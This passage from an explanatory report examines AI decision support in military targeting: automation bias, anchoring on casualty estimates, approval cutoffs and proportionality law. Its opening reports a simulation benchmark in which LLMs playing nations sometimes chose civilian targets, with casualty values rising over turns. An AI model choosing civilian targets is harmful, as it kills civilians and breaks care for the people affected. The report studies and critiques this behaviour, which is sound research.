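| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

All three models chose civilian targets in some runs. The list of actions stated what each target was, so these were not identification errors. The average casualty value also rose as the simulations progressed for every model. This increase matters for planning software that works through many steps, because a single-question test could miss it.

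Some of the differences between models are less certain than they appear in the table. The only statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. The models did not differ significantly in dual-use strikes. The region had no clear effect on civilian strikes, although two models struck fewer dual-use targets in the South China Sea.

The share of runs with a civilian strike can also make a typical agent's behaviour seem worse than it is. Six nations taking three actions in each of 14 turns make 252 choices per run. LLaMA-3.1's average of 3.47 civilian strikes is about 1.4 percent of those choices, and Gemini-2.5's is about 0.4 percent. Even 0.4 percent would be alarming if these were real recommendations and nobody caught them, but it does not show that a model usually prefers civilian targets.

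Drinkall acknowledges that the design may have encouraged aggression, because half of the available actions were strikes. The study has no human comparison group, so it cannot show whether military officers would have done better in the same game. The casualty values do not account for the time of day, the local population or any warning to civilians, and Drinkall uses them only to compare models.

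The benchmark also does not test collateral damage estimation. The models played whole nations, had no targeting staff or lawyers to review their choices, and did not have to forecast casualties or refer a strike to a higher authority. They were commercial versions not adapted for military use, and Claude was not among them. All three predate 2026, so the results cannot show how current models would behave. A closer test would give a model the file for one proposed strike, including an outdated building record, and check whether its recommendation mentioned the record's age.

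## How do a displayed estimate and a cutoff affect human judgement?

If an outdated record lists a school as a warehouse, the officer who approves the strike may still prevent deaths by noticing a playground in a recent photograph. Whether officers look for such signs depends partly on how they respond to the numbers and labels on the screen. Several experiments have tested whether people follow a machine's advice about whom to attack, but there is much less evidence on how people respond to a casualty estimate or a cutoff.

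### Relying too much on a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) add in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that people may favour a system's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. An officer makes an error of commission by approving a strike on a bakery because software labelled it a weapons store, and an error of omission by asking no questions about a warehouse because the software raised no alarm.

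Checking a system's output takes effort and seems wasteful when the system is nearly always right, so people can make more automation-bias errors with a more accurate system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

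In an invented example, a good system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. Officers trust it and check one recommendation in ten, so about nine errors get through, assuming that every check of a wrong recommendation finds the mistake. A worse system gets 100 wrong, but officers check 95 percent of its recommendations, so only about five errors get through.

The effect can be large among professionals. In a flight-simulator experiment published in 1992, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots with an engine fire to shut down the other engine. Three-quarters of them did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. A quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

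Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found something similar in two simulated drone exercises, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried. After hearing a robot's opinion, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot said it could be wrong, and it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

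The 135 participants in the first experiment reversed their answers in 58.3 percent of the cases where the robot disagreed and 1.2 percent of those where it agreed. Their first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time, but in the rounds where the robot disagreed, their final answers were right 53.8 percent of the time.

The participants deferred selectively. They were more willing to abandon an answer that was wrong, or one in which they had little confidence. If they had been equally likely to give up right and wrong answers, their accuracy in those rounds would have fallen to about 46 percent. They were also less willing to change an answer from "ally" to "enemy" than the other way round.

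Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble real targeting. Participants never learned who had been right, so they had no way to discover that the advice was worthless. No group received advice from a human, so the experiments show that people trusted bad advice too much but can't show whether they trusted it because it came from a machine. A physical robot had no more influence than a projected one, and in the second experiment the most human-looking version earned only modestly more trust than the least human-looking one.

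In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet identified a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had done the same task in an earlier nine-country survey.

The cadets were less prone to bias than the public, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. One reason to expect this was that cadets learn about AI and know that they may have to use it in combat. There was also reason to expect the opposite, since officers who expect a fast battlefield might hand more of their judgement to software.

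Defense One (2026), a news site on military affairs, called this reassuring, and it is, up to a point. About 45 percent of the invited cadets volunteered, and they took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey. The cadets attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the cadets' training caused the difference.

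Automation bias does not simply decrease as people learn more about AI. In the full nine-country survey of 9,000 adults, people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most. In a study from the US National Intelligence University, Hood (2023) found a related divide between self-described experts and non-experts. The non-experts accepted an AI agent's recommendations more readily when it presented them differently each time, while the experts engaged with more sophisticated algorithms only grudgingly. The recommendations concerned user interface settings, so little was at stake.

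In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked participants to shoot or hold fire in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without labels from the software Athena AI. The labels had no significant effect on participants' choices in simple scenes where they felt confident in what they saw. The researchers concluded that both the ethical alarm about such software and the hope that it will improve decisions may be premature.

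### Distrusting a machine

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the effect in *Algorithm Aversion* and found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts often preferred a human forecaster, even after seeing the model do better. People lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a human who made the same mistake.

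Later experiments suggest that obvious mistakes damage trust more than equally large ones that are harder to spot. Mistakes in casualty estimates are often hidden. If reviewers never find the bodies under a collapsed roof, the officers who relied on an estimate of zero have no reason to trust the next estimate less.

Rejecting a machine's output can also kill civilians. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

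Soldiers may trust machines less when their own side is in danger. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes a 2017 study by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald in which soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops on the ground were under fire. Others, especially drone operators, disputed the findings.

### The Israeli experiments

The largest of these experiments with military participants found distrust instead of automation bias. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky published it as *Black Box Warfare* (2026) in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. Before the project had results, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* left open whether military personnel would defer to AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or prefer human intelligence because they worried about AI's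 limits and about who would be accountable.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, an essay by Shereshevsky (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, describes two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a detailed replica of a decision-support system that a military had used for targeting. Participants considered proposed strikes, some with intelligence from human intelligence officers and others with intelligence from the system. They were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from humans, and the gap was widest when collateral damage was high.

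Shereshevsky writes that giving participants more detail eliminated the gap. The paper's abstract, which the security technologist Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, makes the weaker claim that "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations. A commenter on Schneier's post adds that the second experiment showed three items of source data for each strike. The commenter also reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. Those details are second-hand, but they suggest that the software is only one influence on a decision to attack.

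Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay gives the size of the gap. In a sample this large, even a modest gap would be statistically significant. If one experiment had 1,000 participants in two equal groups, and about half of them approved the strike, roughly 6 percentage points would be enough. A gap of that size could affect many decisions in a long campaign, but it would be far from a general refusal to act on AI.

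Shereshevsky says the study found no evidence of automation bias. This seriously challenges a claim that legal and ethical writers often repeat without experimental support. But the study's main comparison is between two sources of intelligence, and it does not measure how well people detect errors. Suppose 20 of 100 proposed strikes rest on a misidentified target, and officers approve 70 strikes on human intelligence but only 60 on the system's. The 10 additional strikes they refuse could all be mistaken or all be sound, and we cannot tell which from the lower approval rate.

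Calling the lower approval rate "aversion" is also debatable. If a system is less accurate than human analysts, as the Pentagon's 2024 data indicated for Maven, it is sensible to approve fewer strikes based on its information. The lower rate is a bias only if the system's information was as good as the officers', or if participants had reason to think it was.

The effect of more detail also has two possible explanations. Source data may have let participants judge each recommendation on its merits, which is what the researchers mean by more thoughtful evaluation. It may also have made the recommendations more persuasive, whether or not they were right. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to include some wrong recommendations and test whether the extra detail helped people reject them.

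If officers distrust a machine mainly when the expected harm is high, they will be least sceptical when the casualty estimate is low. A cutoff also exempts these low-estimate strikes from a second review, even when the estimate is low only because the software missed people.

Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. Participants knew that nobody would die, and another reader of Schneier's post wondered whether they behaved differently because researchers were watching. The simulated strike was also new to them, whereas a real operator may have seen hundreds of similar files that week.

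### Why the results differ

| Study | Task | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Remember whether an image showed enemies or allies | Answers before and after random advice from a robot | Most people changed their answer when the robot disagreed |
| Kahn and colleagues | Identify a military target | Cadets and the public, with advice from an algorithm or an analyst | Cadets had better-calibrated trust |
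| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Shoot or hold fire in a simulated scene | Choices with and without AI labels | No significant difference in simple scenes |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Approve or reject a strike | Intelligence from a decision-support system or from human officers | Less approval with the system, especially at high collateral damage |

The findings conflict less once the comparisons are clear, because someone can rely too much on a machine and still rely even more on a human colleague. Holbrook's experiment does not rule out that participants would have followed a human adviser in 70 percent of disagreements, and the Israeli participants might have accepted bad recommendations from both sources.

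How much people can see for themselves probably also affects their judgement. Holbrook and colleagues made their images hard to remember, and participants' average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100. In the Australian experiment, people could rely on what they saw, and the labels had little effect. A commander reading a casualty estimate is usually closer to the position of Holbrook's participants, because nobody in the command post can see how many people are in a house.

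High stakes may increase caution, as the Israeli results suggest, but they do not guarantee it. Holbrook's participants said they took the task seriously, yet most still deferred to the robot. One difference is that the robot repeatedly left the final choice to them. Research outside the military suggests that people rely heavily on a machine's advice but resist letting it make the decision.

People can adjust their trust in a machine only if they find out when it was wrong, and Holbrook's participants never did. In a real campaign, operators may come to trust a system because it is right about tanks, and still trust it when it is wrong about a school. None of these experiments followed people through weeks of routine use. Soldiers' accounts of very brief checks in Gaza describe such use, so a short experiment cannot refute them.

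### Anchoring on the displayed number

A casualty estimate can also affect judgement through anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have already seen. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel that stopped at either 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of UN members were African countries. The median answer was 25 among people who saw the 10 and 45 among those who saw the 65, although the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the question.

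A casualty estimate does contain information, so it ought to have some influence. The bias lies in giving it too much. A simple model of the officer's final view is:

final view = w × displayed estimate + (1 − w) × own estimate

Here w is the weight that the officer gives to the displayed number. If both estimates have independent errors that average zero, the best weight depends on their typical size:

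best w = (own error)² ÷ [(own error)² + (displayed estimate's error)²]

In the rocket case, the displayed estimate for the smaller bomb is 2 casualties. Suppose drone video shows several cars outside the house, and an officer who had not seen the estimate would expect 10. If the officer's typical error is 3 and the displayed estimate's is 6, the best weight for the displayed estimate is 9 ÷ (9 + 36), or 0.2, which gives a final estimate of 8.4 casualties. An officer who weights the two numbers equally gets 6, so anchoring has lowered the figure used in the proportionality judgement by 2.4. A displayed estimate that was too high would raise the officer's figure in the same way.

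Without a published error rate for the estimates, officers cannot calculate how much weight to give them. They may also find it harder to question an estimate shown as a whole number with no range.

The target-identification experiments may understate anchoring, because Holbrook's participants and the West Point cadets gave their own answers before they received any advice. A commander will often see the estimate first and may never form an independent view.

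A label or an image can also set a starting point for a person's judgement. Drone video covers only part of a neighbourhood for part of a day, and what lies outside the frame is easy to forget. An infrared camera can detect body heat at night but loses colour, so a red cross on a vehicle may be invisible. On 16 July 2014, drone operators identified several figures in Gaza as Hamas operatives, and the strike that followed killed four children. Israeli military investigators blamed a misreading of the drone images. The operators may have anchored on the first label, or they may have failed to recognise children from above. An investigation of one strike cannot separate these causes the way an experiment can.

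### Treating the cutoff as permission

Because a cutoff carries authority, an officer who sees an estimate of four civilian casualties and a cutoff of five may feel that superiors have already accepted four casualties. The officer can then end up checking whether the estimate is below five instead of judging whether the harm is excessive.

Research on proportionality judgements suggests why that substitution would be tempting. In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested legal and moral experts in 11 countries, military officers in two countries, and laypeople. The Israel Democracy Institute, which was involved in the study, reports a sample of 289 academics and 234 officers. The researchers examined whether experts agreed with one another, responded to relevant facts, and resisted bias.

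Experts and officers, unlike laypeople, responded well to relevant facts. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, by Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, had similarly found that 331 legal experts adjusted their views on targeted killings when relevant facts changed. But the experts in the later study disagreed widely on how many civilian deaths would be acceptable. A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, argues that this disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance.

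An officer with no agreed standard for proportionality might well use the cutoff as one. This is an inference from the disagreement, since these findings concern proportionality judgements, not approval limits. If it is right, a cutoff could make officers' decisions more consistent without making them better. Officers could also treat every strike above the cutoff as forbidden when it only needed higher-level approval.

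If a cutoff of five influences the staff, estimates in military records should bunch at or just below it. Suppose a year of strikes includes 40 with an estimate of four, 60 with an estimate of five and only 10 with an estimate of six. The cutoff would be a likely explanation for the drop, but the staff might have responded to it by choosing smaller bombs, reworking the estimates or cancelling the strikes above the limit. To learn which, an investigator would need the earlier plans and a reliable count of the casualties.

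Even that would not show how officers judged proportionality. To find out, researchers would have to show officers the same strike with different cutoffs and ask separately whether the strike was within their authority and whether the harm was excessive.

### Sharing responsibility

Several people have worked on a strike before the commander sees the estimate. This can lead to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less responsible when others share a task. Each person may check less carefully because someone else, or the software, appears to have checked already.

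Extra reviewers can then add less protection than they appear to. Suppose that one careful reviewer would catch half of all faulty estimates. Three equally careful reviewers, working independently, would catch 87.5 percent. If each of them relaxes because of the other two and catches only 20 percent, together they catch about 49 percent:

1 − 0.8³ = 0.488

That is slightly worse than one careful reviewer alone.

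Devitt (2022) describes how people who work with targeting AI may become detached from decisions that no longer feel like their own, or suffer moral injury, meaning lasting distress from taking part in something that violates their values. An operator can also become a "moral crumple zone", the person who takes the blame for a failure of a larger system. Devitt argues that people can fairly be blamed only if they understood the situation, were able to intervene and had real control over the decision. An officer who sees an estimate of "2" without the population density, the building record or the record's date may not understand the situation well enough to be fairly blamed.

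This argument is theoretical, and there is little direct evidence for it in targeting. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three survey experiments with the American public. They varied the machine's autonomy and asked how much blame drone operators deserved when a mistake killed civilians. The responses measure how outsiders assign blame, which may differ from how responsible operators feel or how carefully they check.

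Fear of blame could instead make officers more cautious. Kahn and colleagues note that people generally judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same. An officer may therefore prefer to reject a risky strike than to explain later why they trusted a machine. This could explain some of the caution reported in *Black Box Warfare* at high levels of collateral damage, although this is a guess.

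### Deciding with little time

Faster target production leaves less time for each decision unless the staff grows too. An officer who reviews 10 strikes in a 10-hour shift has an hour for each, but only 12 minutes for each if there are 50. Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 in a day.

A hurried person is likely to skip checks that take effort, such as opening an old building record or asking for another drone pass. The displayed number takes no effort to read, so its influence may grow. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) points out that when aircraft are running out of fuel and an AI highlights one building, this narrows the choice before the commander has weighed any alternatives. The commander might examine that building carefully and never learn of a safer target two streets away.

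None of the experiments above tests Talbert's argument. Holbrook's participants saw each image only briefly but could take as long as they wanted to decide. It is also uncertain whether haste makes people rely more on machines, since the crew of the Vincennes had very little time and still overrode the system.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments appears to have varied a casualty cutoff, or to have shown people different casualty estimates alongside the same independent evidence about who was present. *Black Box Warfare* comes closest, because its scenarios involved different levels of collateral damage. It shows that expected harm changes how people treat a machine's advice, but not how far a wrong estimate would mislead them or how a limit on their authority would affect their judgement. Militaries may have tested these effects without publishing the results.

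A suitable experiment would give certified analysts and experienced commanders realistic strike files in which the researchers know the true number of people at risk. Some files would contain a correct estimate. In others, the estimate would be wrong for a reason that a careful reader could find, such as a building record that conflicts with a recent photograph. The researchers would then randomly vary one feature at a time:

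| Proposed effect | What the researchers vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The same wrong estimate, attributed to software or to an analyst | People find fewer errors when they think it came from software |
| Distrust of machines | The same correct estimate, attributed to software or to an analyst | People reject it more often when they think it came from software |
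| Anchoring | An estimate of 2 or 12, with the same evidence | People's own estimates move towards the number by more than its reliability justifies |
| Cutoff as permission | A cutoff of 10 or none, with an estimate of 8 | More people judge the harm acceptable when there is a cutoff |
| Shared responsibility | Two later reviewers or none | People check less when others will review the strike |
| Time pressure | One minute or 20 minutes | People find fewer errors in one minute, beyond those they had no time to read |

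Participants would record their own casualty estimate and say whether the harm was excessive before choosing to approve, refer or redesign the strike. The software would log which records they opened. Without these measures, a higher approval rate under a cutoff of 10 might show only that participants understood their orders, not that the cutoff changed their judgement of the harm.

Such a study would be large but feasible. Researchers would need about 385 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in approvals from 50 to 60 percent, assuming one decision per person. Testing two estimates with three cutoffs would require six groups, or about 2,300 people, slightly more than took part in the Israeli experiments. Asking each person for many decisions would reduce that number and let researchers compare decisions on the first file of the week with those on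 the two-hundredth, when checking has become routine.

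## Can a computed number stand in for the legal judgement of proportionality?

A casualty estimate covers only part of the harm side of the proportionality test, and the commander must still judge whether that harm would be excessive. Few lawyers claim that a program can make that judgement alone. Lawyers disagree over whether computed numbers help the commander judge or gradually replace the commander's judgement.

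### Why the test resists calculation

A programmer who wanted to automate the rule might start with an inequality:

the attack is unlawful if H > k × A

Here H is the expected civilian harm, A is the anticipated military advantage, and k is the amount of harm that one unit of advantage can justify. H combines different kinds of harm, because two casualties may mean two deaths or two broken arms, and damage to homes also counts. A has no unit. Destroying a bridge might delay an armoured column by six hours, and killing a commander might disorganise a group for a week, but no scale converts either result into lives. The treaty gives no value for k, and Statman and colleagues found that experts disagreed widely about it.

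Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, recount that some delegates negotiating the protocol in the 1970s objected that the proportionality rule compared values with no common measure. These delegates feared that a claimed military advantage could easily override the protection of civilians. The conference adopted the rule anyway, and the ICRC accepts in its commentary that the rule allows "a fairly broad margin of judgment". The British military manual requires the advantage to be "identifiable and quantifiable", but it contrasts this with a "pious hope" of long-term improvement, so the phrase probably refers to a specific benefit rather than a figure.

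Lawyers also disagree about what belongs in H. For example, a strike might cut the power to a water-treatment plant and make people ill weeks later. According to *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), a post on the ICRC's law blog, planners must take such indirect and delayed effects into account. Schmitt and Schauss report that the 2016 edition of the Pentagon's law of war manual excludes "remote" harm because it is too hard to predict, but they would include indirect harm if it is foreseeable. Anyone who designs an estimation tool has to follow one of these views.

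A similar problem arises when the harm is uncertain. Suppose that a house is empty unless a family of 10 has returned, that the chance of this is 30 percent, and that the planned bomb would injure everyone inside. The average is three casualties, although the real number will be either 10 or zero. Schmitt and Schauss report three expert positions that bear on such a case:

| Position | Casualties to count |
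|---|---:|
| A minority of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, on cyber warfare: less likely harm needs less advantage to justify it | 3, if probability simply scales the harm |
| The majority of the same experts: harm counts in full if the attacker reasonably expects it, and not at all if it is speculative | 10 or 0 |
| The experts behind a Harvard manual on air and missile warfare: harm counts if it is more likely than not | 0 |

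A programmer who makes the tool display "3" has therefore taken a side in a legal dispute, perhaps without knowing it.

Lawyers judge the final decision by the standard of the reasonable military commander, which Dorsey describes as what a trained and competent commander would decide under similar conditions, given the information known at the time. Lawyers applying this standard do not excuse a commander for a sincere but absurd belief, or blame one for facts that emerged later. The information available includes the computed estimate, along with any drone video that contradicts it and any warning from an analyst that the building record is old.

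### Dorsey's argument

Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, has made the most developed case that numbers are displacing the legal judgement of proportionality. She set it out in a 2025 policy note and extended it in *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), an article for the *International Review of the Red Cross*. Her argument has five steps, which need different kinds of support.

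| Step | Kind of claim | Present support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A commander must judge proportionality case by case, after taking all feasible precautions | Legal | Wide agreement on case-by-case judgement; dispute over which indirect harms count |
| 2. Estimates and cutoffs narrow attention to what staff can count | Empirical | Documented omissions from the estimates; little evidence on whether commanders forget what is missing |
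| 3. AI increases the speed and number of targeting decisions | Empirical | Published figures on output; few on the time spent on each decision |
| 4. Commanders then defer to the output and lose the ability to judge for themselves | Empirical | Mixed experiments on deference; apparently none on commanders' skills over time |
| 5. Some of the resulting attacks are unlawful, and civilian harm rises | Legal and empirical | Depends on strike records that militaries have not published |

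For the second step, Dorsey draws on the Vietnam War, when the US military scored villages on measures such as enemy presence and government control in a program called the Hamlet Evaluation System. Subjective and manipulated data made the scores a poor guide to actual conditions. Critics gave the name McNamara fallacy, after the US defence secretary of the time, to the wider error of treating whatever is hard to measure as unimportant. Gunneflo and Noll (2023) offer a more theoretical explanation in *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*. They argue that AI support fits proportionality reasoning particularly well because both rest on cost-benefit analysis.

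Vietnam shows that numbers can mislead an army, but investigators can in principle check a casualty estimate, unlike a village score, against a count of the dead and injured. American doctrine partly answers Dorsey's concern that planners go straight to weighing casualties and neglect precautions, because under the 2015 method analysts look for a less harmful weapon before they estimate casualties. The concern is stronger where a force starts from a high cutoff. With a cutoff of 10 in the rocket case, the large bomb, with its six expected casualties, would need no referral, and staff in a hurry might neglect their duty to consider the smaller bomb.

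The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. If commanders kept questioning the output, the earlier steps would describe a faster process with imperfect tools, which is a lesser problem. Experiments on automation bias give conflicting results, and no public research has tested whether people anchor on casualty estimates. As evidence for the loss of skill, *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* relies partly on a medical study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer after working with AI support. The comparison is suggestive, but doctors usually find out whether the patient had cancer, while commanders seldom learn the full toll of a strike. Commanders may therefore have had less chance to develop the skill to begin with.

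Dorsey also predicts that the level of civilian harm commanders accept will drift upward. Targeting is a repeated cycle, so the harm they accept this month can become the starting point for next month's planning. An auditor could test this by comparing the estimates that commanders approved for similar targets over a campaign. If those estimates rose while the value of the targets stayed the same, that would be good evidence for her view.

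With Luke Moffett, another law professor, she restated the argument after the 2026 strikes on Iran, in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026). They call the proportionality judgement "not quantifiable, but contextual" and argue that AI has widened the range of people and objects that armed forces treat as targets. They don't rule out military use of AI, but they treat the high civilian toll in Iran as evidence against the promise of precision. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the toll alone doesn't show how much of the harm was due to the software and how much to the size of the bombing campaign.

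### The case for estimation tools

The words "expected" and "anticipated" in the treaty require commanders to consider harm before it happens, so a commander who refused to estimate it could not apply the rule. Without a computed estimate, the commander would have to rely on someone's guess. This is a good argument against banning computed estimates, but it doesn't answer Dorsey, who accepts that software may inform a decision and objects to commanders letting it make the decision.

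A second defence is that a structured estimate may be better than intuition. Schmitt is a law professor who also teaches at the US Naval War College, and Schauss is a US Army lawyer. They use formulas to show how uncertainty should enter a targeting decision. One of them deals with the risk that the target is really civilian:

weight of unintended harm = value of what would be lost × chance of misidentification × chance that the weapon destroys it

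In an invented example, a supposed weapons store has a 20 percent chance of being a bakery, and the bomb has a 90 percent chance of destroying the building, so the chance of destroying a bakery is 18 percent. The commander would then compare that risk with the value of destroying a real weapons store and the chance of success. The American casualty formula leaves this risk out. In this case, writing the problem as a formula leads the commander to consider more, the opposite of what Dorsey's second step predicts.

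Schmitt and Schauss say that treating their formulas as mechanical calculations "would badly distort our intent", and that nobody can express the value of an attack mathematically. Their work supports using numbers as an aid to thinking, but offers little support for software that decides whether an attack is proportionate.

*The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* argues that AI is likely to make some of the vaguer elements of targeting law more objective, and that the law will evolve as a result. *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations based on SARSA and PPO Models* (Maathuis, 2026) uses simulations to test two reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and reward. It reports high classification accuracy and concludes that such models are viable tools for assessing proportionality in real time.

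A casualty forecast can be checked against the number of people who were hurt, but the accuracy of a verdict of "excessive" is only its agreement with the answers that the designer treated as correct. If competent lawyers disagree about those answers, a score of 99 percent means that the model closely matches one view among several.

Taylor Woodcock, another legal scholar, reached the opposite conclusion about what the technology can do. According to the Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023), she found that the systems available then could not make the contextual and value-based judgements that proportionality requires. Better models could overturn that finding. But even a model that reasoned as well as an experienced military lawyer would not settle who must make the decision and answer for it.

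The third defence is that a number leaves a record. Investigators can examine the estimate, the date of the image and the weapons the staff rejected, but if the commander relied on an unrecorded hunch, they have only the commander's memory. The two camps agree on much of this. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* urges militaries to measure the same kinds of harm before and after a strike, so they can correct estimates that are consistently too high or too low. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for common practices on auditing and post-action review.

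An investigator could not review proportionality from the casualty estimate alone. With a record that reads "expected casualties: 6", they could check the forecast but not whether six was excessive. The file would also have to state the military advantage the commander expected, for example "prevents the launch of 40 rockets within the hour". Without it, a review of the legal judgement would test only whether the strike followed the approval rule, because the easiest thing to check is whether the estimate was below the cutoff.

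### The ICRC's position

*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report on military decision-support systems that the ICRC commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel, includes the ICRC's own observations. In them, the ICRC states that humans must make the legal determinations, including whether expected civilian harm would be excessive. Those who decide, and their superiors, bear the responsibility and cannot transfer it to a program. The ICRC says they may consider a system's output, expressly including collateral damage estimates. But a commander who relies solely on any one output for a legal assessment is unlikely to meet the obligation to consider all available information.

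Dorsey, Schmitt and Schauss, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff could all accept most of this. The harder issue is how much a person has to do before the decision is really theirs. The ICRC wants users to be able to understand an output, challenge it, check it against another source and disregard it, and to have enough time to do so. It also warns about systems that merge several steps into one result. When separate analysts check what a building is used for, count the people and choose the weapon, each has a chance to notice a mistake. If a single program does all three jobs, the officer may be left to decide only whether to trust it.

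### Two strikes on either side of a cutoff

In the first hypothetical case, the cutoff is five civilian casualties and the estimate is four, so the strike needs no higher approval. The target is a courier who carries routine messages for an armed group, which can replace him by the next morning. He is in a crowded tea shop, and the attacking force has no other way to reach him before he leaves the area. If the estimate is exactly right, the strike would cause four civilian casualties and delay routine messages by perhaps a day. That is excessive on almost any view, so the strike is unlawful.

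The estimate was already perfect, so a better estimation tool would not have helped. Now suppose that the courier is carrying the final order for an attack on a base with 600 soldiers, and that the attack can't begin without it. The screen still shows "4" and the result is still "low", but a reasonable commander might now approve the strike because its expected military advantage is greater, and the estimate doesn't include that advantage.

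In the second case, the cutoff is again five, but the estimate is nine. The target is a missile launcher parked between houses, and its crew is about to fire at a bridge that 800 soldiers are crossing. No smaller weapon would destroy the launcher in time, and a warning would only make the crew fire sooner. The officer refers the strike to a higher authority, who approves it. The strike may well be lawful. An officer who fired without asking would be disobeying orders, unless the rules on self-defence allowed it, but the nine expected casualties would be no more or less excessive.

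A force could get a sensible result in both cases by varying the cutoff with the target's importance, as US forces did against the Islamic State. If it set the cutoff at zero for couriers and 15 for missile launchers, the courier strike would go to a higher authority and the launcher strike would not. A cutoff that varies this way comes closest to standing in for the legal test, because the target categories roughly reflect military advantage.

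But the people who write such a list assess the advantage in advance, for a whole category of targets. Under this list, an officer could approve a strike with 14 expected casualties on a launcher that has run out of missiles, because it still counts as a launcher. The more closely the categories follow military value, the more tempting it is to treat the list as the proportionality judgement, although its writers have never seen the target. Dorsey's argument is most persuasive here, and it would apply equally to a list on paper.

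### What a commander needs to know about error

The ICRC says that for a system to support lawful decisions, its users must have some means of assessing its limits in the specific context of use. An overall accuracy figure would not be enough. Suppose that a tool displays "2" for a house, and that a military has reliable casualty counts from 100 earlier strikes for which it also displayed "2". The figures are invented:

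| Number of strikes | Actual casualties in each | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 80 | 1 | 80 |
| 15 | 6 | 90 |
| 5 | 30 | 150 |

The tool overestimated casualties in 80 of the 100 strikes, so its makers could truthfully describe it as usually cautious. But the strikes caused an average of 3.2 casualties each, well above the displayed figure, and five of them caused nearly half the total. A commander who knew only that the tool was usually cautious would rely on it too much.

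Multiplying the displayed figure by 1.6 would correct the average, but it would not identify the next strike that injures 30 people. To do that, the commander needs to know what the five worst cases had in common. If all five involved building records more than two years old, an old record is a reason to ask for another drone pass. The legal significance of a 5 percent chance of injuring 30 people depends on how the dispute described earlier is resolved. Counting harm in proportion to its probability would add 1.5 expected casualties, while a "more likely than not" threshold would add none. Even under that threshold, the duty of precaution may require another look if there is time.

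To rely on an estimate reasonably, a commander would therefore want to know at least:

- how large the errors are for this kind of building and weapon, in which direction they run, and how bad the worst ones are
- which kinds of harm the tool leaves out
- where the data on this particular target came from and how old they are
- whether the sources that agree with the estimate are independent of it

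No public record of this kind exists for American casualty estimates. A commander who uses one may still be acting reasonably, because commanders have to decide on the information reasonably available, and a rough estimate, if treated as rough, may be the best there is. Dorsey and Moffett stress that commanders remain responsible when they rely on AI, but a commander can be responsible for a decision and still have made a reasonable mistake.

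A defence ministry has less excuse than a commander for lacking error data, because it can collect the data over several years, while a commander can't do so during a strike. If the law looked only at what the individual commander knew, officers whose military tested its tools and warned them would face a stricter standard than officers whose military never tested anything. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* suggests avoiding this perverse result by reading the duty of precaution as requiring militaries to compare their forecasts with the outcomes. That reading is plausible but not settled. The Lieber Institute's *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, an expert project that could address the question, was still in preparation in May 2026.

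## What has been reported about estimates and cutoffs in Gaza?

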